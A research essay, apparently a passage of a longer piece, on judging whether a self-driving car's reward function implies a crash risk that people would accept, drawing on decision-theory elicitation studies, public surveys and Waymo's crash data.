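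Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar failure in newer models. They varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, and the models hardly changed how often they declined to answer. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues' results can also be used to divide the loss between two causes. On a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.537 after adjustment for the size of the penalty. When the researchers withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the correct threshold, the score rose to −0.087. Declining every question would have scored 0, so most of the loss came from answering when stated confidence was below the threshold, and the rest from stating too much confidence. This division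 is approximate because, as the researchers acknowledge, stated confidence may differ from whatever estimate actually guides a model's answers.

A third approach ignores the reward function and infers trade-offs from what the agent does. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) begins with a car that has to decide whether to brake for an object that may be a pedestrian or a bag. The car calculates a score from its sensor readings and brakes if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it brakes for more pedestrians but also makes more needless stops. If the threshold is the best one by the car's own standards, lowering it slightly must do as much good as harm by those standards, which reveals how the car weighs failing to brake for a pedestrian against braking for a bag.

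For example, suppose the car meets 100,000 objects, of which 100 are pedestrians. Lowering the threshold a little would make it brake for another 1% of the harmless objects, which is 999 needless stops. It would also brake for another 0.5% of the pedestrians, or half a pedestrian on average. If the designer considers that trade break-even, they are treating a missed pedestrian as being as bad as 1,998 needless stops. The car should then brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 1 in 1,999. In the terms of the test, braking is the safe default, driving on is the gamble, and p is 0.9995.

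Bontempi extends the idea to continuous choices such as speed. In a simulated 250 km trip with a four-hour limit, driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of being late. If driving one km/h faster raises the accident risk by 0.1 percentage points and lowers the risk of being late by 2 points, a car that would neither speed up nor slow down is treating an accident as 20 times as bad as being late. Bontempi compared ten speed profiles in this way, and also recovered how heavily each of 20 simulated agents weighted the two braking errors relative to each other.

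The method needs no access to the reward function, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial system. But it assumes that the agent's behaviour is optimal and that the observer knows the true risks. A car that drives fast because it underestimates the danger would look like a car whose reward function gives accidents little weight. Bontempi makes a similar assumption about people. If a car trained in the Arizona desert drives the same way in the centre of Naples, a driver who accepts it is, on this account, implicitly placing a lower weight on human life. But the driver may not know how dangerous the car is there.

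A controlled test would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could put a trained agent in a simulator where they set the danger, for instance by narrowing the gaps in traffic at a junction, and measure how often it crashes if it goes. The crash rate at which the agent starts to wait is the policy's own tolerance. They could then compare that rate with the reward function's p to see whether the two differ, and compare the agent's predicted crash rates with the real ones to help explain any difference.

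### What a pass establishes

A reward function passes if its implied risk tolerance is no higher than the acceptable risk level. For the three trajectories in the test, a reward function that passes ranks the safe default above any gamble that fails more often than people accept. This ranking is the same whichever algorithm someone later uses to maximise expected return.

A pass covers only the trajectories in the test. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −19,990 for a crash, so p is 0.9995. The designer then adds 0.1 for each checkpoint the car passes, to encourage progress. On a direct trip with ten checkpoints, p hardly changes. But a car that circles the same checkpoint 200 times collects 20, more than the 10 for arriving. Knox and colleagues have a separate check for such loopholes, which starts from the behaviour of trained agents. A pass also doesn't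 show that the reward function includes everything people care about. If it leaves out passengers' comfort, braking hard doesn't lower the reward.

A failure is more conclusive than a pass, provided that the acceptable risk level is sound. It means that the reward function accepts a specific gamble that people would refuse, and training does not correct that fault. The trained car may still drive well, as the self-play agents did.

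## Asking people how much risk they accept

The test compares a reward function with an acceptable level of risk, so an error in that level can make the verdict wrong. One way to find the level is to describe the test's three outcomes to people and ask for their own indifference points. Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble, and most of their experience with it comes from medicine. People can answer it, but their answers depend on the format of the question, sometimes enough to change the result of the test.

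### A session, step by step

Health researchers use the standard gamble to measure how bad an illness is. In one experiment, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, asked 45 healthy volunteers about six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis. A session went roughly like this:

1. The volunteer read a description, such as some trouble walking and moderate pain.
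2. A computer offered two options. One was to live in that condition for the rest of a normal life expectancy. The other was a gamble that gave good health with probability p and death within a week with probability 1 − p.
3. The computer changed p, jumping between high and low values and closing in, until the volunteer could no longer choose.
4. The volunteer confirmed that the two options seemed equally good.

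If a volunteer stops at p = 0.9, the condition has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and good health is 1. Health researchers want that utility, but someone testing a reward function can use the probability directly. If the certain outcome is staying parked and the gamble is between arriving and crashing, a person who stops at p = 0.999 accepts one crash in 1,000 trips. The interviewer would also have to say how long the trip is, what it is for and how bad the crash is.

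Another common version fixes the gamble and varies the certain outcome. Van Osch and colleagues offered an even chance of a full life expectancy or death within a week, and varied the number of healthy years the volunteer could have for certain. For driving, an interviewer could fix the chance of a crash at one in 1,000 and offer a safe train that arrives half an hour late, then an hour, then two, until the person has no preference between the train and the car. For people who maximise expected utility, both versions reveal the same preferences.

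### Two versions, two answers

Suppose someone says that an even chance of $100 is worth a certain $40. If we later ask which chance of $100 would be as good as a certain $40, they should say 50%. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this kind of check in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. Each participant gave either a certain amount or a probability, and later answered a linked question that asked for the other. Groups differed in which they gave first and in whether the questions involved gains or losses.

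*The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility* (Morrison, 1998) compares answers to four pairs of questions in each of four groups. In all 16 comparisons, people were more cautious when they set the probability than when they set the certain amount, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

People's poor grasp of probability can't fully explain the mismatch. If the person in the example treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%, they do so in both questions, so the two answers should still match. Hershey and Schoemaker propose that people who see a fixed certain amount start to treat it as their own. They then see the gamble as bringing either a gain or a loss, and they dislike the possible loss.

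Hershey and Schoemaker also considered an endowment effect, the extra value people place on something because they already have it, and concluded that it couldn't explain the pattern by itself. Morrison disagrees. If the question starts from a certain outcome, people want better odds before they give it up, which makes them look more cautious than they are. If it starts from a gamble, they want a larger certain amount in exchange, which makes them look less cautious than they are.

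Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this with wording that did not mention ownership. Half of 136 students compared a fixed gamble with various certain amounts, and the other half compared a fixed certain amount with various gambles. The first group was almost risk-neutral. Students in the second group were three to four times as likely to be risk-averse.

The indifference-point test has the same format as the question that makes people cautious, with the parked car fixed and the probability varied. A designer who compares a reward function with people's answers to the matching question should therefore expect people to give the stricter of their two answers.

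Questions about buying a lottery and questions about selling it may not measure the same trait. The economist Jonathan Chapman and his co-authors asked a representative sample of 3,000 US adults, with real incentives, the most they would pay for a lottery and the least they would accept to sell it. Across people, the two prices had a slightly negative correlation. Each price was relatively stable over time, so the answers weren't just noise.

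Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the direction and size of the bias depend on the gamble's probabilities and outcomes, and can change when people are shown an explicit starting value. In a standard gamble, the first p shown might act as a starting value.

### How prospect theory explains the bias

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose under risk without claiming they should choose that way. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current situation. A loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Psychologists call this loss aversion, and a common estimate is that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains.

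People also treat probabilities as if they were different numbers. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With these values, probabilities below roughly one third get too much weight, and larger ones get too little. For example, a 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.71, and a 10% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.17.

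We can use these numbers to work backwards from a stated answer. Suppose someone says that driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance of arriving is 0.9. Put crashing at 0, arriving at 1 and parking at an unknown utility U between them. If parking is the reference point, arriving is a gain of 1 − U and crashing is a loss of U. The two balance when

w(0.9) × (1 − U) = 2.25 × w(0.1) × U

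which gives U = 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) = 0.65. Prospect theory therefore implies that parking is only 65% of the way from crashing to arriving, although the person asked for a 90% chance. Distorted probabilities alone would account for the difference between 0.90 and 0.81, and loss aversion for the rest.

The result depends on the reference point. U is 0.71 if the person sees all three outcomes as gains, perhaps because they compare everything with the crash, and 0.83 if they see them all as losses. Van Osch and colleagues favour the mixed case, with the certain outcome as the reference point, because that outcome stays fixed throughout the question. They admit that little is known about how people choose a reference point.

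Economists disagree about how well prospect theory works. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) compared five methods of measuring utility and found that prospect theory fitted the answers better than its rivals. It improved on expected utility mainly when one option was certain, and not when both were risky. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011) found that expected utility works well when outcomes are far from certain but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. Andreoni and Sprenger reject prospect theory's weighting function and think a direct preference for certainty is the simplest explanation.

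Harrison and Swarthout conclude in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that the later version of prospect theory explains their experimental data poorly. Chapman's survey is also hard to reconcile with it, because the gap between people's buying and selling prices was unrelated to their measured loss aversion.

These critics mostly dispute the explanation, and there is more agreement about where the problem occurs. Expected utility describes people worst when they compare a gamble with something certain. The indifference-point test requires exactly that comparison, because its safe default is certain by definition.

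### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make both options risky, as McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed in *Lottery Equivalents*. For driving, an interviewer could offer an even chance of staying parked or crashing, and ask what chance q of arriving, with a crash otherwise, would be equally good. Under expected utility, p = 2q, so an answer of q = 0.49 means p = 0.98.

Replacing the certain outcome with a coin toss between a parked car and a crash avoids the pull of certainty, but it requires very precise answers. A person whose p is 0.999 would have to answer 0.4995, and one whose p is 0.99 would have to answer 0.495. Few people could plausibly tell those apart. The question is also strange, since no traveller faces such a coin toss.

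Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to remove the probabilities from the calculation altogether. In their experiment on length of life, participants imagined having one of two diseases without knowing which. They had to choose between two operations:

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 more years of life | 6 more years |
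| New operation | 2 more years | Y more years |

Each participant named the Y that made the operations equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years. Each participant's answer then replaced the 6 in the table, and the question was repeated. The average rose to 17.0 years, and two more rounds gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years.

In every round, the new operation costs three years under disease 1, and the participant says how much extra life under disease 2 would make up for it. If s is the weight the participant gives to disease 2, and u is the utility of a number of years, the answers from the first two rounds mean that

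s × (u(11.3) − u(6)) = (1 − s) × (u(5) − u(2))

s × (u(17.0) − u(11.3)) = (1 − s) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand sides are identical, so going from 6 to 11.3 years is worth as much as going from 11.3 to 17.0. The weight s cancels, so this holds even if the participant distorts the probability or doesn't know it. Four equal steps give utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Wakker and Deneffe then checked the standard gamble against these utilities. For example, they asked people to consider a gamble that gives the longest life or else 6 years, and to say what chance of the longest life would make it as good as the first step for certain. A person who maximises expected utility should say 0.25. The table shows the average answers from this experiment and a similar one on money. The third column applies the correction from the previous subsection, with the certain outcome as the reference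 point.

| Utility from the trade-off method | Stated p, years of life | The same, corrected | Stated p, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

People asked for better odds than their own utilities justify, and the gap was wider for years of life than for money. That suggests the problem would be serious for crashes. The evidence is weak, though, because only 20 people answered the probability questions about life, and those questions always came last.

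The correction helps in the first two rows but overshoots in the third, leaving the answer slightly further from 0.75 than it was before. This check is rough, because correcting an average answer isn't the same as averaging corrected answers. But it is a reason to be wary of applying a standard formula to high probabilities, which are the ones that matter for driving.

The trade-off method takes more questions than a standard gamble, and each question involves two risky options. Wakker and Deneffe excluded 13 of the 54 people in the experiment on length of life, some because their answers were incomplete or contradictory and four because no length of life was long enough for the last round. The method also needs outcomes that the interviewer can vary smoothly. Years of life and money work, but arriving, parking and crashing don't, so a designer would first have to express those three outcomes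 on a common scale, such as money or time.

Correcting the answers afterwards takes less work. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed formulas like the one above for both versions of the standard gamble. In their experiment, the corrections removed the disagreement between the versions. They recommend the formulas for cases where the interviewer can't go back and resolve the inconsistencies with the person.

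Van Osch and colleagues applied the corrections to their arthritis data and compared the results with the time trade-off, which asks how many healthy years would be as good as a full life with the illness and so involves no probabilities. The uncorrected standard gamble gave the highest utilities. The correction that treats every outcome as a gain came closest to the time trade-off, and the mixed correction gave lower utilities than either. Van Osch and colleagues still prefer the mixed correction, because they think the time trade-off gives utilities that are too high. There is no unbiased measure to compare against, so the data don't show which correction is right.

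For a reward function, the choice of correction can matter a great deal. The next table applies the mixed correction to four possible answers.

| Stated p | Stated tolerance for crashes | Corrected p | Corrected tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 trip in 10 | 0.65 | 1 trip in 3 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 0.911 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.981 | 1 in 53 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99984 | 1 in 6,100 |

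The correction loosens stricter answers more. At one in a million, the two tolerances differ by a factor of more than 160, so a reward function could fail against one and pass comfortably against the other. The last row shows how much the result depends on the correction, but I would not trust it as an estimate of anyone's preferences, because it extends a curve from laboratory gambles far beyond ordinary probabilities.

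### What people ask of self-driving cars

Surveys about self-driving cars usually ask people whether a stated level of risk is acceptable, instead of using the standard gamble. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China this way. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed both sets of answers.

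Each participant rated the risks of either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. They read statements about how many people a year die in crashes, such as one in every 10,000, and rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. Other statements covered injuries and property damage. The researchers counted the last two ratings as acceptance, fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each risk, and used it to estimate the risk that a given share would accept.

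| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual figure used for comparison | 85 | 188 |
| Accepted by half, human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accepted by half, self-driving | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Liu, Wang and Vincent summarise the difference between the last two rows by saying that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, the ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 and 2.4, and for damage to property it was 3.5 in both countries. The figure of four to five comes from comparing two groups, and no participant stated it directly.

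The same table supports a much stricter target. The risk that half the Korean respondents accepted from self-driving cars is about 1/38 of the actual risk on their roads, and for the Chinese respondents it is less than 1/300. A designer could cite this survey to require that self-driving cars be five times as safe or several hundred times as safe. These targets differ because people said they would accept far less risk from human drivers than they already live with.

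Part of that gap may come from the rating scale. The study counts people who find today's road deaths hard to accept as rejecting them, even if they drive to work anyway. Counting "hard to accept" as acceptance would have raised every figure in the last two rows. The ratio between the two kinds of vehicle might have changed less than the figures themselves, since both groups used the same scale.

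In a follow-up, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. This group rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 out of 10, while another group gave a taxi with an average human driver 4.62. The two groups were about equally willing to ride, but the group told about the self-driving taxi felt more afraid. These results fit the fivefold figure, but the study didn't include taxis that were twice or 20 times as safe, which might have had similar results.

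Two more experiments, with 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students, tested possible reasons. The students judged a taxi ride with either an average human driver or an equally safe self-driving car. They found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, by 0.73 points out of 10 in China and 0.56 in South Korea. In both countries, lower trust in the car's driving accounted statistically for the difference, while greater fear did not. Fear did help explain why the Korean students were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

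Another likely reason is that people are confident in their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in 2021 that people demand extremely safe cars partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will think a car that matches the average is twice as dangerous as driving themselves. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because a majority can't be better than the median driver, although a few terrible drivers could make most people better than the mean.

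None of these samples represents a whole population. Interviewers in the two-country survey approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and the later experiments used mostly students. The participants also had no experience of self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so researchers could ask people who have ridden in one the same questions.

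### Chances near one in a million

Some of the probabilities in driving are easy enough to grasp. At an estimated 2,000 km per collision, the drunk teenager has one collision in every 200 trips of 10 km. But the chance of dying on any one trip is only one in 100 million, if one person in 100,000 dies on the roads each year and each person makes 1,000 trips a year. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that their fitted curves could be distorted because people often misread very small numbers.

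Those curves are logarithmic, so each tenfold fall in risk raises acceptance by the same number of percentage points. In a population of a million, reducing the risk from one death per 1,000 people to one per 10,000 prevents 900 deaths. Reducing it from one per million to one per 10 million prevents fewer than one death but raises acceptance by the same amount on the curves.

The curve could mean that people ignore the size of small risks, but it would look the same if each person had a precise limit and those limits ranged evenly from one in 1,000 to one in 10 million. In that case, it would show how much people disagree. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to check whether each person's answers change sharply at some level and stay consistent when the interviewer asks again.

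The taxi experiments give more direct evidence that acceptability ratings respond weakly to the level of risk. On a ten-point scale, Korean students rated the acceptability of risk at 4.01 on average for a self-driving taxi as safe as the average driver. The group told about a taxi five times as safe gave an average of 4.61. An 80% reduction in danger raised the average by 0.6 points, although these were different groups and people may be reluctant to use the top of such a scale for any risk.

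An interviewer can avoid asking about tiny probabilities by chaining gambles, which means splitting one hard comparison into easier ones. Suppose we want to know what chance of death is as bad as a guaranteed minor injury. We first ask what chance of a serious injury would be as bad as the minor one, and the person says 2%. Then we ask what chance of death would be as bad as the serious injury, and they say 1%. Multiplying the two gives 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

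But errors multiply too. If people are cautious and each answer states half the risk they would really accept, a single gamble is off by a factor of two and this chain by a factor of four. Morrison points out that chained gambles gave higher utilities than single ones in several health studies, and treats a British survey of 414 people about road injuries as further evidence. McCord and de Neufville also warn that chaining answers can magnify a bias.

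Pictures might help, such as a grid of dots with one dot in red. A grid for one in 1,000 fits easily on a page, but a grid for one in a million needs a thousand rows of a thousand dots, and most people would probably see only a grey square. It may be more useful to change the unit and ask about a city's yearly deaths or a lifetime's chance of a crash, which are numbers of ordinary size. The designer can then convert the answer to a risk per trip. The new unit could introduce its own framing effect, though in the original Chinese survey Liu, Yang and Xu got similar results whether they stated risks per person or per kilometre driven.

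### Obeying the answers or correcting them

One argument for correcting people's answers is that they are inconsistent. If a person accepts a crash on one trip in 100 when asked in one format and one in 20 when asked in another, a reward function can't match both answers, and neither format was chosen because it elicits wiser ones. Wakker and Deneffe accept expected utility as a standard for good decisions but recognise that people depart from it when they answer questions. They think an analyst should use cross-checks to find a client's inconsistencies and ask the client to resolve them.

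Too much caution can also cause deaths. Liu, Wang and Vincent describe a forecast by the policy researchers Kalra and Groves (2017), who compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the forecast, the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years. Requiring the cars to be four or five times as safe means cutting the risk by 75% to 80%, which is close to the stricter policies.

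Those who would accept people's answers as given object that the correction formulas treat every departure from expected utility as a mistake without showing that it is one. If Andreoni and Sprenger are right that many people value certainty, a person who wants much better odds before giving up a safe afternoon at home hasn't miscalculated. Loss aversion could also be either a mistake or a preference, since people may overestimate how bad a loss will feel, or they may know that a crash on an unnecessary trip would be harder to live with.

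Correcting people's answers for bias also carries a practical danger. In the range that matters for driving, the usual corrections all make people look more tolerant of crashes. A company that wants to deploy its cars sooner therefore has an interest in finding the answers biased, and it can choose among several corrections. Liu, Wang and Vincent add that people may react so strongly to crashes by barely safer cars that they abandon the technology, which would defeat the purpose of deploying early. The researchers regard the acceptable level of risk as a political matter.

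I think the causes should be treated separately. If someone overweights a tiny probability and changes their answer after seeing it as deaths per year in their own city, the first answer was an error. If they understand the numbers and still want extra protection against a loss, that is a preference, and the target should reflect it. If nobody can go back and ask, the designer can calculate the test result with both the stated and the corrected figure. Many published driving rewards would fail with either figure. Even after correction, a person who asks for 0.999 tolerates a crash on only about 2% of trips, compared with 20% for the "normal" driver of Distelzweig and colleagues.

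Distrust needs different treatment, because it is a belief about the car. The students who found the self-driving taxi's risk less acceptable had been told that it was as safe as a human driver, and some of them may not have believed it. That could be reasonable, given how little experience anyone had with such cars. Making the collision penalty five times as large would change the trade-offs the car is trained to make, but it would give passengers no new reason to believe the safety figures. Independent crash data would address the doubt directly, and might also show how much of the fivefold demand remains once people trust the numbers.

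## Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, money values and law

People's answers about risk depend on how an interviewer asks. Their behaviour may be better evidence, since someone who drives to work every day has accepted the risk of doing so. Wages show how much people want in return for danger, and regulators have set some explicit limits. Any of these can be used to estimate acceptable risk, but the assumptions required can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

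### The human drivers in the original test

Knox and colleagues compared their reward functions with three groups of US drivers: the safest age group; 16- and 17-year-olds; and drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The first two crash rates come from AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, a 2017 research brief by Tefft. The brief divides the number of drivers in police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015 by the distance that drivers of the same age covered, taken from a national survey.

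| Drivers | Police-reported crashes per 100 million miles | Kilometres per police-reported crash | Kilometres per crash, including unreported ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60–69 | 241 | 668,000 | 303,000 |
| Aged 50–59 | 315 | 511,000 | 232,000 |
| Aged 16–17 | 1,432 | 112,000 | 50,000 |
| Aged 16–17 and drunk (37 times the risk) | about 53,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 |

The last column uses a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. The estimate appears in *Safety Impact*, a web page where Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes its crash data. The last column is the better comparison for most reward functions, because they penalise every collision, including scrapes that no driver would report.

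Knox and colleagues' published comparison differs from its source in two places. It gives 50 to 60 as the safest age, but drivers in their sixties crash less. It also says that the strictest reward function, LeTS-Drive's, accepts 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk teenager has. With Tefft's rate and the 37-fold multiplier, the teenager drives about 3,000 km per crash, while LeTS-Drive's reward function accepts a crash every 1.02 km, which is about 3,000 times as many. A mix-up of units could explain the difference, because the teenager's figure is about 1,890 in miles. The corrected benchmark is 50% stricter than the 2,000 km used so far, so every reward function that failed against the old figure still fails.

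The multiplier is the weakest part of the estimate. Knox and colleagues take it from a 2007 conference paper by Peck and colleagues, who estimated the risk for drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08%. Such estimates come from case-control studies, which compare drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. For *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*, Compton, Blomberg and colleagues collected data on 4,919 drivers in 2,871 crashes in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale. A week after each crash, they returned to the same place at the same time of day and sampled two passing drivers, which gave them 10,066 drivers for comparison. If, for example, 10% of the crashed drivers and 1% of the others were drunk, the odds of being drunk would be 11 times as high among those who crashed.

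One multiplier may not suit every age. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008) reanalysed the data from those two cities and found that alcohol raises the risk more for drivers under 21 than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that a blood alcohol level of about 0.09% multiplies the risk of a fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash by 11 for drivers aged 35 and over and by 52 for males aged 16 to 20. Applied to the teenager, the lower multiplier gives 9,900 km per crash and the higher gives 2,200 km. Both multipliers are for fatal crashes, though, and alcohol may raise the risk of minor ones less.

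The estimate also involves some double counting, because the multiplier compares drunk drivers with sober ones, but Tefft's rate for teenagers already includes the drunk ones. If teenagers drove 1% of their distance drunk, their sober crash rate would be about a quarter lower than the published rate, and the drunk teenager would drive 4,100 km per crash. The published rewards still fail the comparison despite these problems, but the drunk teenager's figure is accurate only to within a factor of a few, which would matter for a reward function that came close to it.

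Which drivers are worst depends on whether we count all crashes or only fatal ones. Teenagers have over three times as many crashes per mile as drivers aged 80 and over, but the older group has slightly more fatal crashes, at 3.85 per 100 million miles against 3.75 for teenagers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety attributes this to the frailty of older people, who are more likely to die in a crash that a younger driver would survive.

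### Why a crash rate is not an indifference point

People who choose to drive might still do so if the risk were much higher. Suppose driving is worth $1 per kilometre to someone after fuel and time, and they think a collision costs $50,000. Dividing penalty by reward, as for a driving agent, gives a break-even point of one collision per 50,000 km. Someone who puts the cost at $400,000 breaks even at one per 400,000 km. If both actually crash once per 500,000 km, both will drive, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which break-even point each has.

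The crash rate of willing drivers gives only a minimum for the risk they accept. If they drive D kilometres per collision, their break-even figure is at most D and could be far lower. A reward function that tolerates twice the average driver's crash rate is therefore consistent with how people drive, though it may still be a bad reward function.

Knox and colleagues recognise that their benchmarks are very rough bounds. They reason that because American society lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving, its indifference point should be between the two. On the corrected figures, that means between 3,000 and 112,000 km per police-reported crash, though both ends of this range are open to challenge.

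Lawmakers can ban drunk driving on the assumption that drivers have better alternatives, so the ban doesn't show that a drunk trip is worse than no trip. Take a 10 km trip home that is worth $50 to a drunk driver who would otherwise be stranded. At one crash per 3,000 km, the chance of a crash is 1 in 300. If a crash costs $10,000, the expected cost is $33, and driving leaves the driver $17 better off than staying put. A $20 taxi would leave the driver $30 better off, so a ban makes sense even though driving drunk is better than staying put. If a crash costs $70,000, the expected cost rises to $233, and driving drunk is worse than either alternative. Lawmakers could have had either case in mind, and we can't infer which from the ban.

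Teenage drivers are a special case too. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues that the US tolerates young drivers because its way of life requires it and because they soon improve. They are also a small share of the traffic, and other drivers make up for some of their mistakes. He imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. On Tefft's figures, drivers aged 18 and 19 crash 2.3 times as often per mile as drivers in their fifties. Licensing a small number of young drivers doesn't mean that a legislature has accepted that crash rate for every car.

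Drivers also impose risk on other people, such as pedestrians, who have no say in the decision to drive. That decision shows at most what a driver accepts for themselves and their passengers.

Choices that people nearly made differently would be more informative. If traffic falls by half in a heavy snowstorm, the drivers who went out but nearly stayed at home are close to their indifference points, and researchers could estimate those points from the crash rate that day. The estimate would have to allow for how urgent the remaining trips were and for drivers who misjudged the ice.

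### Robotaxis as a new benchmark

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no human driver, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

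| Outcome of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, km per crash | Human drivers, km per crash | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 2.4 million | 430,000 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 5.5 million | 1.0 million | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 146 million | 7.5 million | 95% (85–99%) |

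The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare independent events, and the human figure as exact. Treating the human figure as exact is reasonable because human drivers cover so many more miles that nearly all the statistical uncertainty is in Waymo's count. The last row is based on only three serious crashes, so one or two more would change it noticeably.

The human benchmarks are a larger source of uncertainty. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police records miss. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbags or serious injuries because it has no estimate of underreporting for them, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they should. The benchmarks cover only ordinary streets, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its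 cars drive most.

That weighting matters because human risk varies so much by place. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a fivefold difference in deaths per mile between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. If a designer compares a city taxi with a national average, the error could be larger than the difference they want to detect.

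An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but the reduction was smaller. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is one crash per 1.26 million km for Waymo and one per 396,000 km for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on about 64 crashes, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the result was less favourable in Austin, although Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

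New cars are safer than old ones whoever drives them, so a robotaxi's safety record could overstate how well its computer drives. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy: automatic emergency braking could make a car safer overall and hide that its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human-driven cars in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference.

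The advantage varies with the severity and type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark and its rate of injury crashes was 80% below. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind by a driver who isn't looking. In the newest data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%.

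In the Korean and Chinese surveys, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. On these figures, Waymo's cars are about 3 times as safe as human drivers by the insurers' count, 5.6 times as safe for injuries and 19 times as safe for serious injuries. Koopman and Widen cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, which found that a four- or fivefold improvement was only tolerable and that broad acceptance required roughly a hundredfold improvement. Whether the cars meet public demand therefore depends on which crashes we count and which survey answer we use.

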